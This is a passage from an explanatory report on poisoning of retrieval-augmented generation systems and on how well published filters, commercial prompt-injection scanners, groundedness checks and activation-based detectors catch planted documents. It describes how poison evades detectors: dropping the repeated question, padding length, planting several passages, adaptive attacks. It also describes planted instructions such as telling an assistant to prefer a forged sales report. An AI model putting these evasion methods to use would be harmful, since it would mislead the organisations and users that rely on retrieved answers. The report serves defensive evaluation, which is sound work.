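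Clean passages must also be relevant to the question to outvote the poisoned ones. Most of the questions Cheng and colleagues examined had at most five relevant clean texts in the whole corpus. On a company drive, Alice's memo may be the only document with the right figure. If the system retrieves it with Eve's poisoned report and eight clean but unrelated files, the memo and the report could both look like outliers, because both push the encoder towards an answer.

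RAGDefender can cope with a poisoned majority because it relies instead on false passages resembling one another more than true ones do. In the second example, it might well discard Eve's three reports. But if passages A, B and C in the first example were near-copies of one memo and Eve had worded her two reports differently from each other, RAGDefender could discard the true passages while RAGSentinel kept them. Choosing the right filter for a question would require knowing in advance which group of passages was poisoned.

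## Whether the filters' reported detection rates hold in use

The filters worked well in reported tests. RAGuard missed 4% to 8% of PoisonedRAG's passages, and RAGSentinel cut attack success to between 3% and 11% when one passage in ten was poisoned. An organisation can expect similar results only if the filters detect poisoned passages in general, not just those in the test sets.

The filters' designers argue that the reported detection rates hold in use, because an attack should leave traces however the attacker words it. Critics argue that researchers made most of the poisoned test documents using a few published methods, and that the filters respond to features of those methods that an attacker could leave out.

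Kumar and Sahaym (2026) defend the opposing view in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, an October preprint. Their main evidence concerns PoisonedRAG, which most evaluations use or imitate. Its released code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage, so a filter could do very well on such passages just by detecting the question.

### The question inside the poison

Kumar and Sahaym propose two measurements of a set of poisoned passages that don't require running a filter. Containment is the share of poisoned passages that include their target question verbatim, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. Length overlap is the share whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean documents. A text search for the question will find all the poisoned passages if containment is 1, and counting words may be enough to find them if length overlap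 is 0.

They then examined 21 published evaluations of defences. In eight, including TrustRAG's and RAGDefender's, they verified that the poison contained the question. Five more, including the Attention-Variance Filter's, used poison that lacked the question but had repeated text or an unusual length. In one of these five, every clean passage was 100 words long and the poisoned ones ran from 119 to 162, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations used poison with none of these features. They could not classify the remaining six, including RAGuard's, from the published material.

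Kumar and Sahaym also count 12 of 21 evaluations that gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice. Their own table has a plain "no" for only ten, which is still nearly half. The other two must come from three borderline entries, one of which is a system that isn't a detector.

Real attackers also have a reason to repeat the question verbatim in their passages, because it helps the passages rank highly. A filter that forced them to stop would be of some use if their passages then dropped out of the top-k.

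### RAGuard without the cue

Kumar and Sahaym ran the same filters twice on the passages that Zou and colleagues had released for Natural Questions, to see what the question contributes. In the first run, each passage began with its question, as PoisonedRAG's code writes it. In the second, they deleted only the question. The corpus held 24,295 documents, and the system retrieved ten passages for each of 40 test questions.

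The deletion only slightly reduced the share of planted passages that the system retrieved for their questions, from 99% to 93%. Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that the loss would probably be larger in a corpus of millions of documents. The deletion's effect on the filters varied widely.

| Miss rate / false-positive rate | With the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% / 6.5% | 76.3% / 6.1% |
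| TrustRAG, first stage only | 0% / 14.9% | 7.0% / 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% / 2.5% | 17.2% / 11.7% |
| Plain perplexity | 100% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.5% |
| Search for the question alone | 0% / 2.5% | 88.2% / 2.3% |

Kumar and Sahaym included the search in the last row to show how well a detector can do with a single feature, not as a serious defence. When the poisoned passages contained the question, the search caught all of them and flagged 2.5% of clean passages, a better combination than any of the published filters achieved. A good score on this poison is therefore not evidence that a filter is sophisticated.

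RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because at a false-positive rate of 5% RAGuard would still have missed 80% of the poisoned passages. The drop is plausible given RAGuard's design, because a passage that opens with the question is likely to stand out in both its perplexity and similarity tests.

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Kumar and Sahaym's own version of RAGuard missed 19% of the poison even with the question, whereas Cheng and colleagues reported missing 4% on the same dataset. Some of that gap may come from the smaller corpus or from details missing from RAGuard's published description.

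### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

RAGuard's ranking and threshold both failed, but a detector's threshold can also fail while its ranking holds. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when the scores shift relative to a fixed threshold. Suppose a detector flags every passage that scores above 0.50, and an attacker changes the style of the poisoned passages. The numbers below are invented.

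| | Clean passages | Poisoned passages | AUROC | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old style | 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 | 0.97, 0.99 | 1 | 0% |
| New style | 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.40 | 1 | 100% |

The poisoned passages still score higher than all the clean ones, so the AUROC is still perfect, but the detector now catches nothing. A threshold of 0.20 would catch both, but somebody who had only seen the old style would have had no reason to choose it.

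Kumar and Sahaym found a similar case with their own detector, a small neural network trained to recognise poisoned passages. In their medical corpus, the poisoned passages were around 40 words long and shorter than nearly all the clean ones, so the network had learned to flag short documents. When they added scrambled words to the poisoned passages to match the length of the clean documents, the AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but the miss rate at the network's threshold rose from 0% to 98.6%. The share of poisoned passages that reached the model's prompt rose from 0% to 94%.

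With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean passages, the network would have missed 32% instead. An operator can find such a threshold using only clean documents, so this kind of failure can be partly fixed if the operator accepts more false alarms. A smaller adjustment raised the false-positive rate by 1.5 percentage points and lowered the miss rate only to 75%.

Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that this case concerns only one detector, which they built themselves. When they trained a decision-tree model on the same features, it missed none of the lengthened passages, so the fault lay partly in how the neural network used them. But the miss rate of TrustRAG's first stage, a published method, rose from 0% to 83% in the same test. That stage gives a yes or no rather than a score, so its output could not be used to rank passages instead.

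In this test, RAGuard missed 52% of the poison when the added filler was readable prose and none when it was scrambled words. An earlier draft had led with a similar result for plain perplexity, but Kumar and Sahaym withdrew it because readable prose lowers perplexity whatever a passage's length. They were right to withdraw it, since they wanted to isolate the effect of length. The 52% still matters to an organisation because the documents people plant in a real corpus will usually be readable.

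Removing every cue can reduce retrieval of the planted passages more than removing the question alone did. With both the question and the unusual length gone from the medical poison, the network's AUROC fell to 0.503, about chance, but the system retrieved only 18% of the planted passages for their questions. It still retrieved 69% on the financial corpus and 50% on the legal corpus.

Kumar and Sahaym list further limits. They used four corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, 40 test questions per condition and one encoder. In 15 of the 16 combinations of corpus and attack, their own software generated the poison from published templates, and this poison was easier to detect. For example, a plain perplexity filter missed 6% of the medical poison but all of PoisonedRAG's original passages. The containment and length measurements also predicted the wrong direction of change for 40 of 90 combinations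 of corpus, attack and defence. These measurements are useful warnings about a test set, but they don't predict how a particular filter will perform. A conference rejected an earlier version of the paper, and Kumar and Sahaym withdrew all of that version's results, so independent replication would be valuable. Their most convincing test is the one that deletes the question from PoisonedRAG's original passages, because it changes only one thing.

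### TrustRAG's better result

The same preprint contains the best evidence that some filters can detect poisoned passages that don't contain the question. Kumar and Sahaym ran the unmodified released code for TrustRAG's first stage and for RAGDefender on 100 questions, combining the five best clean passages for each question with five poisoned ones. TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages when they contained the question and 98.0% when they did not, along with 12% of the clean passages in both cases. RAGDefender removed 88% of the poisoned passages when they contained the question and 83% when they did not.

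Both filters look for passages that resemble one another. The five passages PoisonedRAG writes for the same question still resemble one another after the question is removed, so the filters are detecting a real trace of the attack. But that trace depends on inserting several passages per question, as PoisonedRAG does. CorruptRAG and the other one-document attacks leave no group of similar passages to find.

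The ten-passage set also gives the filters an easier test than a working system would, because it guarantees five clean passages per question. A working system normally retrieves its top five passages first and filters only those. When Kumar and Sahaym followed that order, planted passages that contained the question took an average of 4.79 of the five places, and all five on 86 of the 100 questions. TrustRAG removed 99% of them, which left no passages on 84 questions. Planted passages that did not contain the question took an average of 2.40 places. TrustRAG removed 85% of those, which left about one planted passage for every three questions.

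An empty context is better than a false one if the system reports that it found nothing. But many systems would let the model answer from what it learned in training, and a removal rate doesn't show whether this happens.

This helps explain the strongest published result for TrustRAG. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks against seven defences, using a common set of questions for each type of attack. Some of the team had also developed CorruptRAG. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers from the top five passages and also judged the answers.

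On Natural Questions, the two simple detectors in the benchmark, one based on perplexity and one on embedding size, made almost no difference. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of questions without a defence and on 60% and 61% with the detectors. The complete TrustRAG, including the stage in which the model uses its own knowledge, cut the success rates of seven attacks that tried to plant a particular answer from between 51% and 97% to between 3% and 6%. With TrustRAG, 68% to 72% of the answers were correct.

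The benchmark's retrieval score for PoisonedRAG was 0.96, on a scale where 1 would normally mean that the system had retrieved every planted passage and nothing else. If the score has that meaning here, the five passages contained hardly any true text for TrustRAG to keep. GPT-4o-mini must then have answered most of these questions correctly from memory, which it could not do for Alice's sales figures.

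TrustRAG may also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. Phantom, one of the 13 attacks, never succeeded on Natural Questions, so its results come close to those of an unattacked system. With TrustRAG, the share of correct answers in that test fell from 99% to 82%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current defences don't provide robust protection. Adding more documents with the correct answers to Natural Questions was simpler than any of the filters and worked well in their benchmark. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11%, and a larger addition cut it to 3%. The same two additions cut the success rate of CorruptRAG's stronger variant from 88% to 50% and then 20%. An organisation could do the same for well-documented subjects such as its expenses policy, but not for a figure that only one memo contains.

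### Answers prevented and answers introduced

Removing poisoned passages is useful only if the answers improve. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, another preprint from October, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared four answers to each question, with and without poison in the corpus and with and without a defence. A defence may stop the attacker's answer on some questions and cause it on others, and this design reveals both effects, which an attack success rate can conceal.

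Let $P$ be the share of questions on which the defence prevents the attacker's answer, and $J$ the share on which it introduces that answer where the undefended system had not given it. The net benefit is

$$N=P-J=r_0-r_1,$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the attack success rates without and with the defence. An evaluation that counts only the attacks a defence stopped reports $P$ and omits $J$.

Dahal and Xiong tested adapted versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with Llama-3-8B as the main model. They first counted an attack as successful if the model's response contained the attacker's answer anywhere, as Zou and colleagues did. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, TrustRAG prevented 20 successful attacks but introduced 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. RobustRAG prevented 15 and introduced 15.

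Both defences were useless by that count, but when Dahal and Xiong read the 40 pairs of answers that had changed under TrustRAG, they confirmed 16 of the preventions and only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 supposed introductions, the model mentioned the attacker's answer but questioned or rejected it, so a reader would have been warned.

GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each of the 100 answers endorsed the false claim, including the answers whose string match had not changed. It found that 35 did without a defence and 11 did with TrustRAG. On Natural Questions, the choice of scoring rule changed which defence performed better.

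| Natural Questions, one planted passage | Answers containing the false claim | Answers judged to endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

In a human check of 100 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, the judge's verdict on endorsement was uncertain in 26 of the 95 cases where the question applied. It matched the human label in 64 of the other 69. The exact counts are therefore approximate, but TrustRAG's advantage over no defence is large enough that a fair number of judging errors would not erase it.

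One of the simplest defences, an instruction telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, increased the number of answers judged to endorse the false claim. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, that number rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Organisations would do well to test such an instruction before relying on it.

It is unclear whether TrustRAG's answers remain useful. On 200 clean questions from HotpotQA, the judge couldn't classify 147 of TrustRAG's answers as correct or incorrect, and on Natural Questions it couldn't classify 139. These answers were long, with a median of about 170 words, while the reference answers were short. The results don't rule out that TrustRAG reduces false answers by making the model vague. The defences tested were also adaptations of the published versions, so the numbers don't apply directly to those versions.

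### One planted passage and five

Dahal and Xiong also tested simple detectors that examine the similarity scores of the retrieved passages. If one passage matches the question much better than the other four, the detector flags the set as suspicious and the system declines to answer. Dahal and Xiong used 500 clean questions to set the threshold so that the false-positive rate would be about 1%.

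With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on 60 questions and the detector caught 59 of them. With five passages, the attack succeeded on 96 questions and the detector caught none, and its AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46. On Natural Questions, the detector caught 32 of 64 successful attacks with one planted passage and 1 of 92 with five. Detection also fell sharply with five planted passages when Mistral-7B wrote the answers.

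The likely reason is that the five planted passages on HotpotQA filled the whole top five, so they all matched the question about equally well and none stood out. An organisation that had tested this detector only against single passages would not have learned that an attacker could defeat it by saving four more files.

Another of Dahal and Xiong's detectors used the lowest of the five similarity scores. With five planted passages its AUROC was 0.000, meaning it rated every poisoned set as less suspicious than every clean one. The planted passages shifted the score in the opposite direction from the one the detector treated as suspicious, so reversing the rule would have separated poisoned sets from clean ones perfectly. Dahal and Xiong did not reverse it, because they would then have been fitting the detector to an attack they had already seen.

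These detectors are much simpler than RAGuard or RAGSentinel, so published filters may not collapse as they did. Still, their collapse shows that an excellent result at one level of poisoning is weak evidence of how a detector will perform at another.

### False alarms when poison is rare

Suppose a filter avoids all these problems and keeps its miss rate and false-positive rate at 5% each in use. Over some months, a company's assistant retrieves 1,000,000 passages, 10 of which are poisoned.

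| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 or 10 | about 50,000 | about 50,000 |
| Let through | 0 or 1 | about 950,000 | about 950,000 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The filter catches nearly all the poison, and still only about one flagged passage in 5,300 is poisoned. In general, if $p$ is the share of passages that are poisoned, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the chance that a flagged passage is really poisoned is

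$$\Pr(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)f}.$$

With $p$ at 0.00001, the false-positive rate matters far more than the miss rate. Cutting the miss rate to 0% would add half a catch on average and leave all 50,000 false alarms. To have only one false alarm per catch, the company would need to cut its false-positive rate by a factor of 5,000, to about 0.001%.

Test sets don't show this because poison is common in them. In Kumar and Sahaym's experiments, 9% to 75% of the retrieved passages were poisoned. At 9%, about two-thirds of the same filter's flags would be correct.

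A filter can discard flagged passages without anyone reviewing the alarms, and a system that retrieves more passages than it needs can lose a few. With five passages per question and independent errors, about 23% of questions would lose at least one clean passage. Most of those would still get a good answer, but the loss is serious where only one document holds the answer.

Whether automatic discarding is worth it depends on the costs. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule: block a passage if the probability that it is poisoned is at least

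$$\tau=\frac{1}{1+\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the cost of letting a poisoned passage through divided by the cost of blocking a clean one. In the company's case, a flagged passage has a probability of about 0.00019 of being poisoned, so blocking pays only if $\rho$ is at least about 5,300. The ratios that Kumar and Sahaym used as illustrations went up to 20. A ratio above 5,000 isn't absurd if the false answer could close a sales region and the blocked passage was one of several copies. For everyday questions about holidays or office supplies, it is hard to justify.

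Poisoned passages are also concentrated on particular subjects. If all ten concern jacket sales in Whoville, the probability of retrieving one is high for Bob's question and practically zero for everyone else's. A company could use a strict threshold for the few subjects where somebody has a motive to lie and a loose one elsewhere, but it would have to know in advance which subjects those are.

### Adaptive attackers

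The filters' designers mostly ran their own adaptive tests and found moderate damage. The results depend on how hard the test attacker tried, so low measured damage doesn't necessarily mean the filter is strong.

Kumar and Sahaym tested their own neural network filter against an adaptive attacker on Natural Questions, and its miss rate rose from 3% to 98%. They then ran the attacker's documents through the other filters without adapting the attack to them. RAGuard missed 90%, RAGDefender 37% and TrustRAG's first stage 7%. But that stage also removed 49% of the clean passages, and RAGDefender removed 24%. Attacks adapted to each of these filters would probably have evaded them more often.

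The starting miss rates in this test are doubtful, however. Kumar and Sahaym say the original passages were the ones without the question, but RAGuard missed only 16% of them, compared with 76% of such passages in the main experiment. The starting rates look more like those for passages that contain the question. If so, part of the increase comes from removing the question, not from the attacker's adaptation. The final miss rates are unaffected.

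### What a convincing evaluation would contain

Kumar and Sahaym propose reporting rules for filters, and Dahal and Xiong's four-way comparison covers much of what those rules leave out. A buyer can use both, along with the problems above, to decide what to ask to see.

- A test on the organisation's own documents, with questions that the model can't answer from memory. Otherwise a filter that deletes everything can look like a success.
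- Poison that doesn't repeat the question or differ in length from ordinary documents, planted both singly and in groups. The results should include how much of it the system still retrieves, because a passage that has dropped out of the top-k hasn't beaten the filter.
- A threshold chosen before the test, with the miss rate and the false-positive rate at that threshold. AUROC is a useful addition but no substitute, and a comparison between filters should hold the false-positive rate equal.
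- The answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without the filter. People should check at least a sample for whether the answer is correct, endorses the falsehood or declines to commit itself.
- An adaptive attacker who works against the filter on sale, preferably from a team that didn't build it.

The test also has to include enough clean passages. If a filter raises no false alarms on $n$ clean passages, a common rule of thumb is that its false-positive rate is at most about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.001%, the company in the example would have one false alarm for each correct detection. To support that rate, a vendor would need to test about 300,000 clean passages with no false alarms. Kumar and Sahaym based most of the thresholds in their experiments on 200 clean documents or fewer.

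## Security products that scan documents, prompts and answers

An organisation that follows the advice to use AI security tools will probably buy a scanning service or download a ready-made detector rather than build a filter from published research. Most of these products look for planted instructions in what the model reads or unsupported statements in what it writes, which is different from looking for false documents.

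### The case for buying detection

The argument for buying one of these products is mainly that it saves labour. Attackers keep changing how they word planted instructions, and a vendor that sees attempts against many customers can retrain one classifier for all of them. A company with a dozen assistants can also apply the same check to each. Microsoft, for example, lets customers set up its Prompt Shields detector as a guardrail and assign it to their models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools). When the detector catches a user trying to override a model's rules, Microsoft's Defender for Cloud service shows the attempt to the security team, which can then warn the people who run the company's other assistants.

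With central updating, a vendor can change its classifier at any time, so the results of a test that a customer ran in spring may no longer apply by autumn.

Products can inspect a RAG system at four points:

- Incoming documents. Microsoft recommends scanning documents, emails and web pages before the model reads them, then blocking unsafe content or passing it to a person.
- The assembled prompt, which contains the user's question and the retrieved passages.
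- The answer, which a product can compare with the passages behind it.
- Patterns of use, such as a sudden rise in queries or in changes to the corpus.

Open toolkits also use simpler techniques. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) compared scanners from LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff on 12,000 prompts. Some scanners search for words typical of attacks, some measure similarity to stored attacks, and some hide a "canary word" in the prompt and raise an alarm if it appears in the answer. The study's malicious prompts were designed to extract a model's hidden instructions, so the scores wouldn't carry over to retrieval poisoning.

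### A classifier for planted instructions

Developers build such a classifier by labeling many texts as attacks or harmless and training a neural network on them. The network scores each new text between 0 and 1, and the threshold for flagging an attack is often 0.5. Because the network learns only what attacks looked like in its training data, it cannot check a document's claims against the facts.

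Prompt Shields checks users' prompts and third-party documents separately. It returns a yes or no for whether each contains an attack, and the customer decides whether a "yes" blocks the request or is only logged. Microsoft's example of a document attack is a passage that tells the model to post a false security warning on the company blog, and its example of a harmless document is a short email with a link.

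Microsoft lists ten classes of document attack. Six consist of "commands", for example to steal data or install malware. Three more are requests or instructions for the model to drop its rules or adopt another persona, and the tenth uses encoding to get around the rules. Microsoft defines one class, "Manipulated Content", as commands related to falsifying, hiding or pushing information, so a forged sales report would count only if it contained a command to the model.

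Eve's plain report contains no instructions to the model for a classifier to detect. Alice's memo gives sales in North Whoville as "$11.1 M, up by 65% from Q3", and Eve's report gives them as "$1.1 M, down by 65% from Q3". Both are ordinary statements in the same format. A classifier that flagged Eve's line for its wording would also flag every honest report of a bad quarter. If Eve adds a sentence telling Copilot to prefer her report, the classifier could flag that sentence.

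Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, measured the difference this makes. The team, at Amazon, built 90 cases in which an agent carries out a routine task and reads text from somebody with an interest in the result. In one, a buyer wants a refund of $1,074.99, although the order record allows only $899.99. The team wrote several versions of the buyer's text. Some order the agent to pay the larger sum, and others state that it is the authorised amount. They then tested DRIFT, a research defence in which a language model removes suspicious content before the agent reads it. The averages for five models were:

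| Attack success rate | No defence | Suspicious content removed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted orders | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| False statements about the current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% |

On the two models the team examined in detail, DRIFT completely removed 78% to 85% of the planted instructions. It removed only 26% to 34% of the texts that misstated the facts or the meaning of a displayed figure. It also deleted legitimate content in 1% to 5% of runs.

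Bob's case is harder than the Amazon cases because he only asked how the jackets were selling. In every Amazon case, the user's request either settled the disputed decision or named the record that did, so a checker had a basis for rejecting the false statement.

Microsoft also offers Spotlighting, a preview feature that is off by default and encodes documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler version that puts markers around outside text. Attacks using false factual claims succeeded 18.9% of the time with the markers and 18.6% without them. This is unsurprising, since a model that doesn't follow instructions in a document may still repeat its false figures.

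Customers can also weaken the protection by exempting trusted sources from document scanning, which Microsoft suggests to reduce false alarms. A company might well exempt its own shared drive, and the reports Eve saves there would then not be scanned.

### Independent tests

Microsoft warns on its *Prompt Shields* page that the service may miss attacks or flag legitimate prompts, and advises customers to add other layers of validation. Its documentation gives no detection or false-positive rate for the service.

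The most useful evidence comes from *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), which tested fifteen downloadable detectors. For two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, Liu replayed the correct tool calls without running a model, which produced tool outputs known to contain no attack. Liu then planted instructions in the data and replayed the same calls. A third test set, BIPIA, is the closest of the three to RAG because it hides instructions in emails, tables and programming advice. Liu also ran the detectors on 7,504 harmless passages from emails, web pages and software documentation.

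The false alarms below were measured at each detector's default threshold. The detection rates were measured at a threshold adjusted to flag 1% of the harmless texts in the same test set.

| Detector | Harmless passages flagged | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
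| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard did best on documents, but its training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. None of the other detectors caught more than 57% of the attacks in BIPIA, and most caught far fewer. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training data. Horizon-Labs led both agent tests, and although its training data did not overlap with the attacks in those tests, it did include similar tool outputs.

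Detection also depends on the type of instruction. Some BIPIA attacks change how the model answers the user's own question, as Eve's added text did. Sheltron caught 87% of these. A general-purpose model that Liu used as a judge caught 1%, possibly because he asked it about actions rather than answers.

False alarms could make some detectors unusable. PIGuard gave the harmless message "Password updated" the highest possible suspicion score, and it wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless passages. If errors are independent and a system retrieves five harmless passages per question, PIGuard would flag at least one of them on about 39% of questions. The equivalent figure for Prompt Guard 2 would be about 0.5%.

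Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same harmless texts he used for the test, which favours the detectors. He did not include commercial services that run only on the vendor's servers. He expects every detection rate to be lower against an attacker who knows which detector is in use.

*ContextLure* (2026) reports one outside result for Lakera Guard, a commercial product. On AgentDojo, Lakera Guard cut attack success from 44.6% to 16.5%, while another detector cut it to 6.2%. These figures come without false-positive rates or the number of runs, so they don't show which detector is better.

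### When a faithful answer is false

Groundedness checks test whether the retrieved text supports the answer. Microsoft trained a language model for this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a source supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a product that reports any unsupported parts of an answer and has an optional preview feature that rewrites them. In one of Microsoft's examples, a chatbot gives an interest rate of 5%, and the feature changes it to the 4.5% given in the source.

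This is a sensible protection against models that invent or misread figures, which they do without any help from an attacker. It doesn't work if the source itself is false. Suppose the system retrieves Eve's report for Bob but not Alice's memo, and the assistant summarises the report accurately. A groundedness check would reach these verdicts:

| Claim in the answer | Eve's report | Alice's memo (not retrieved) | Verdict |
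|---|---|---|---|
| North Whoville fell 65%, to $1.1 million | the same | rose 65%, to $11.1 million | supported |
| West Whoville fell 25%, to $4.1 million | the same | rose 25%, to $14.1 million | supported |
| South Whoville fell 35%, to $5.3 million | the same | rose 35%, to $25.3 million | supported |
| Revenue in Whoville is net negative | the same | net positive | supported |

All four claims are false, but the answer passes. The correction feature could also introduce an error. If Bob had mentioned the true figure for South Whoville, $25.3 million, earlier in the conversation and the assistant had repeated it, the feature would presumably have changed it to $5.3 million, just as it changed 5% to 4.5%.

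The check could be more useful if the system had retrieved both documents. Alice's memo would then contradict every claim that Eve's report supported. A product that showed Bob the conflict would partly undo Eve's instruction to leave Alice out. Microsoft does not document how the service treats conflicting sources, so a buyer should test it with a pair like this.

Microsoft is fairly open about the limitation and tells customers to make sure their sources are accurate and up to date. When the correction feature launched, The Decoder reported that Microsoft promised better agreement with the sources but did not guarantee accuracy. A label such as "grounded" may falsely reassure readers who take it to mean "true".

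### Reading the model's activations

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024), a research method rather than a product, looks for signs of poisoning inside the model that writes the answer. As that model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. RevPRAG collects the activations for the prompt's last token from every layer, and a second, smaller neural network turns them into an embedding.

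Tan and colleagues trained the smaller network on sets of three examples. Two have the same label, "correct" or "poisoned", and the third has the other. If $a$ and $p$ are the embeddings of the matching pair and $n$ that of the odd one out, training reduces

$$L=\max\bigl(\text{Dist}(a,p)-\text{Dist}(a,n)+\text{margin},\,0\bigr).$$

The loss reaches zero once the matching pair is closer together than the mismatched pair by at least the margin. RevPRAG classifies a new answer by comparing it with labelled examples, 100 by default, and copying the label of the nearest one. This takes about two milliseconds.

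Tan and colleagues report that RevPRAG caught 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7% of correct ones in tests on three public datasets and five models. It worked about as well when one of the five retrieved passages was planted as when all five were, which was not true of the simple detectors that Dahal and Xiong tested.

These are the designers' own results, and it isn't clear what the smaller network learned to recognise. Most of the poison followed PoisonedRAG, whose released code repeats the question in each passage. Two other attacks gave similar results, but they alter characters or words in ways that ordinary documents don't. The network seems more likely to have learned the wording of the poison than to detect a clash between the passages and what the model remembers, because it worked about as well on GPT2-XL, an old and small model that remembers little.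 A network that relied on such a clash would be useless for private sales figures, which the model wouldn't remember. A test with well-written falsehoods about private facts would help to settle the question.

RevPRAG also needs access to the model's internal activations, which a customer of Copilot doesn't have. Tan and colleagues suggest that the companies running the models use it. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt once the code is public.

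### Unusual use and stored memories

Monitoring tools track behaviour instead of scanning text. In Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1*, a security-monitoring service called Sentinel raises alerts about unusual updates to a knowledge base and about bulk queries. In one scenario, a salesperson extracts thousands of customer records through Copilot, and the volume triggers an alert. This should work reasonably well for theft, which often takes many queries. Poisoning may be harder to detect because it can take just one file, and saving a quarterly report is normal for Eve.

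In another of Microsoft's scenarios, an insider uploads a fake guide to handling security incidents, and a "canary" document, a decoy that nobody has a reason to open, triggers the alarm. Microsoft doesn't explain why uploading one file would trigger an alarm on another. It presents these cases as illustrations and gives no detection rates.

Products that track answers over time might detect that Copilot's account of jacket sales had reversed. An accurate report of a bad quarter would also reverse it, so such an alert can only prompt someone to check the source. Logs that link each answer to its documents would make that check much quicker.

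Security software could also scan what an assistant saves to long-term memory. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a proposal by the security company Forcepoint for software that gives each item a risk score before the assistant stores it. The software could then reject or quarantine risky items, ask the user to confirm them, or mark them as untrusted. In Forcepoint's demonstration, a travel assistant stored a fake booking provider from a web page and later recommended it. The article gives no test results for the scoring, and a plausible false fact would presumably be as hard to score in memory as in a document.

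### Which poisoning the products can flag

Buyers can reasonably expect a good classifier to flag many planted instructions, including those that tell an assistant to ignore other documents or omit a citation. The number it flags depends heavily on whether its training data resembled the company's documents. Groundedness checks can flag an answer that departs from its sources, and usage monitoring can flag a burst of uploads. None of these products can be expected to flag a single, competently written false report when the system retrieves nothing that contradicts it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from 135 works that detecting injections does not by itself prevent corpus poisoning. One research defence it lists, RAGShield, checks numerical claims across sources and over time, which is closer to what Bob needs.

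A classifier that reliably removed planted instructions would still help Bob. Eve would have to go back to her plain report, which failed as long as the system also retrieved Alice's memo.

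## Separating sensitive data from general data

Filters and scanners miss some poisoned documents, and a false report in ordinary prose is among the hardest to catch. Data segregation limits the damage by keeping groups of documents apart, so that one query can't draw on all of them. A planted document can then mislead fewer people, and a hijacked assistant can reveal less.

Segregation works even if nobody recognises the attack, so nobody has to choose a detection threshold or review false alarms. A permission check compares the user's identity with a document's access list and ignores the text, so an attacker gains nothing by writing more convincingly. If someone plants a false document in the canteen's folder and only the canteen's assistant reads that folder, other assistants' answers about jacket sales are unaffected.

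In 2024, Mandy recommended segmentation, by which he meant isolating sensitive data from broader collections. Eve's false report was not sensitive, though, and she wanted Bob to read it. Whether segregation would have helped him depends on how the company sorts its documents.

### Secrecy and reliability

A company can sort documents by sensitivity, to protect its secrets, or by trust, to protect the correctness of its answers. American military research in the 1970s produced two models, one with rules for each approach.

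The Bell–LaPadula model ranks people and documents by secrecy. People may not read documents above their own level, and they may not write to lower levels because they might copy secrets there. Biba's model ranks them by reliability instead and reverses both rules, so people may not rely on documents below their own level or write to documents above it.

| | Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (reliability) |
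|---|---|---|
| Reading from a higher level | forbids | permits |
| Reading from a lower level | permits | forbids |
| Writing to a higher level | permits | forbids |
| Writing to a lower level | forbids | permits |
| A stranger's email reaches Bob's assistant | permits | forbids |

The last row matters most for retrieval poisoning. A stranger's email contains none of the company's secrets, so a secrecy rule would not keep it from Bob. Such a rule gives the least sensitive documents the widest audience, and these are often the documents that the most people can edit. A company that separates its documents only by sensitivity may therefore expose the most readers to the documents that are easiest to poison.

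Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG that splits the risks into leakage and adversarial manipulation. They count poisoning as manipulation and cover it only briefly, because it lies on the border between privacy and security.

### Separate indexes and the permitted set

The simplest way to keep two groups of documents apart is to give each its own index. A search of one index cannot return a passage from the other. This works well when there are few groups and their boundaries are stable, such as two client companies that use the same software.

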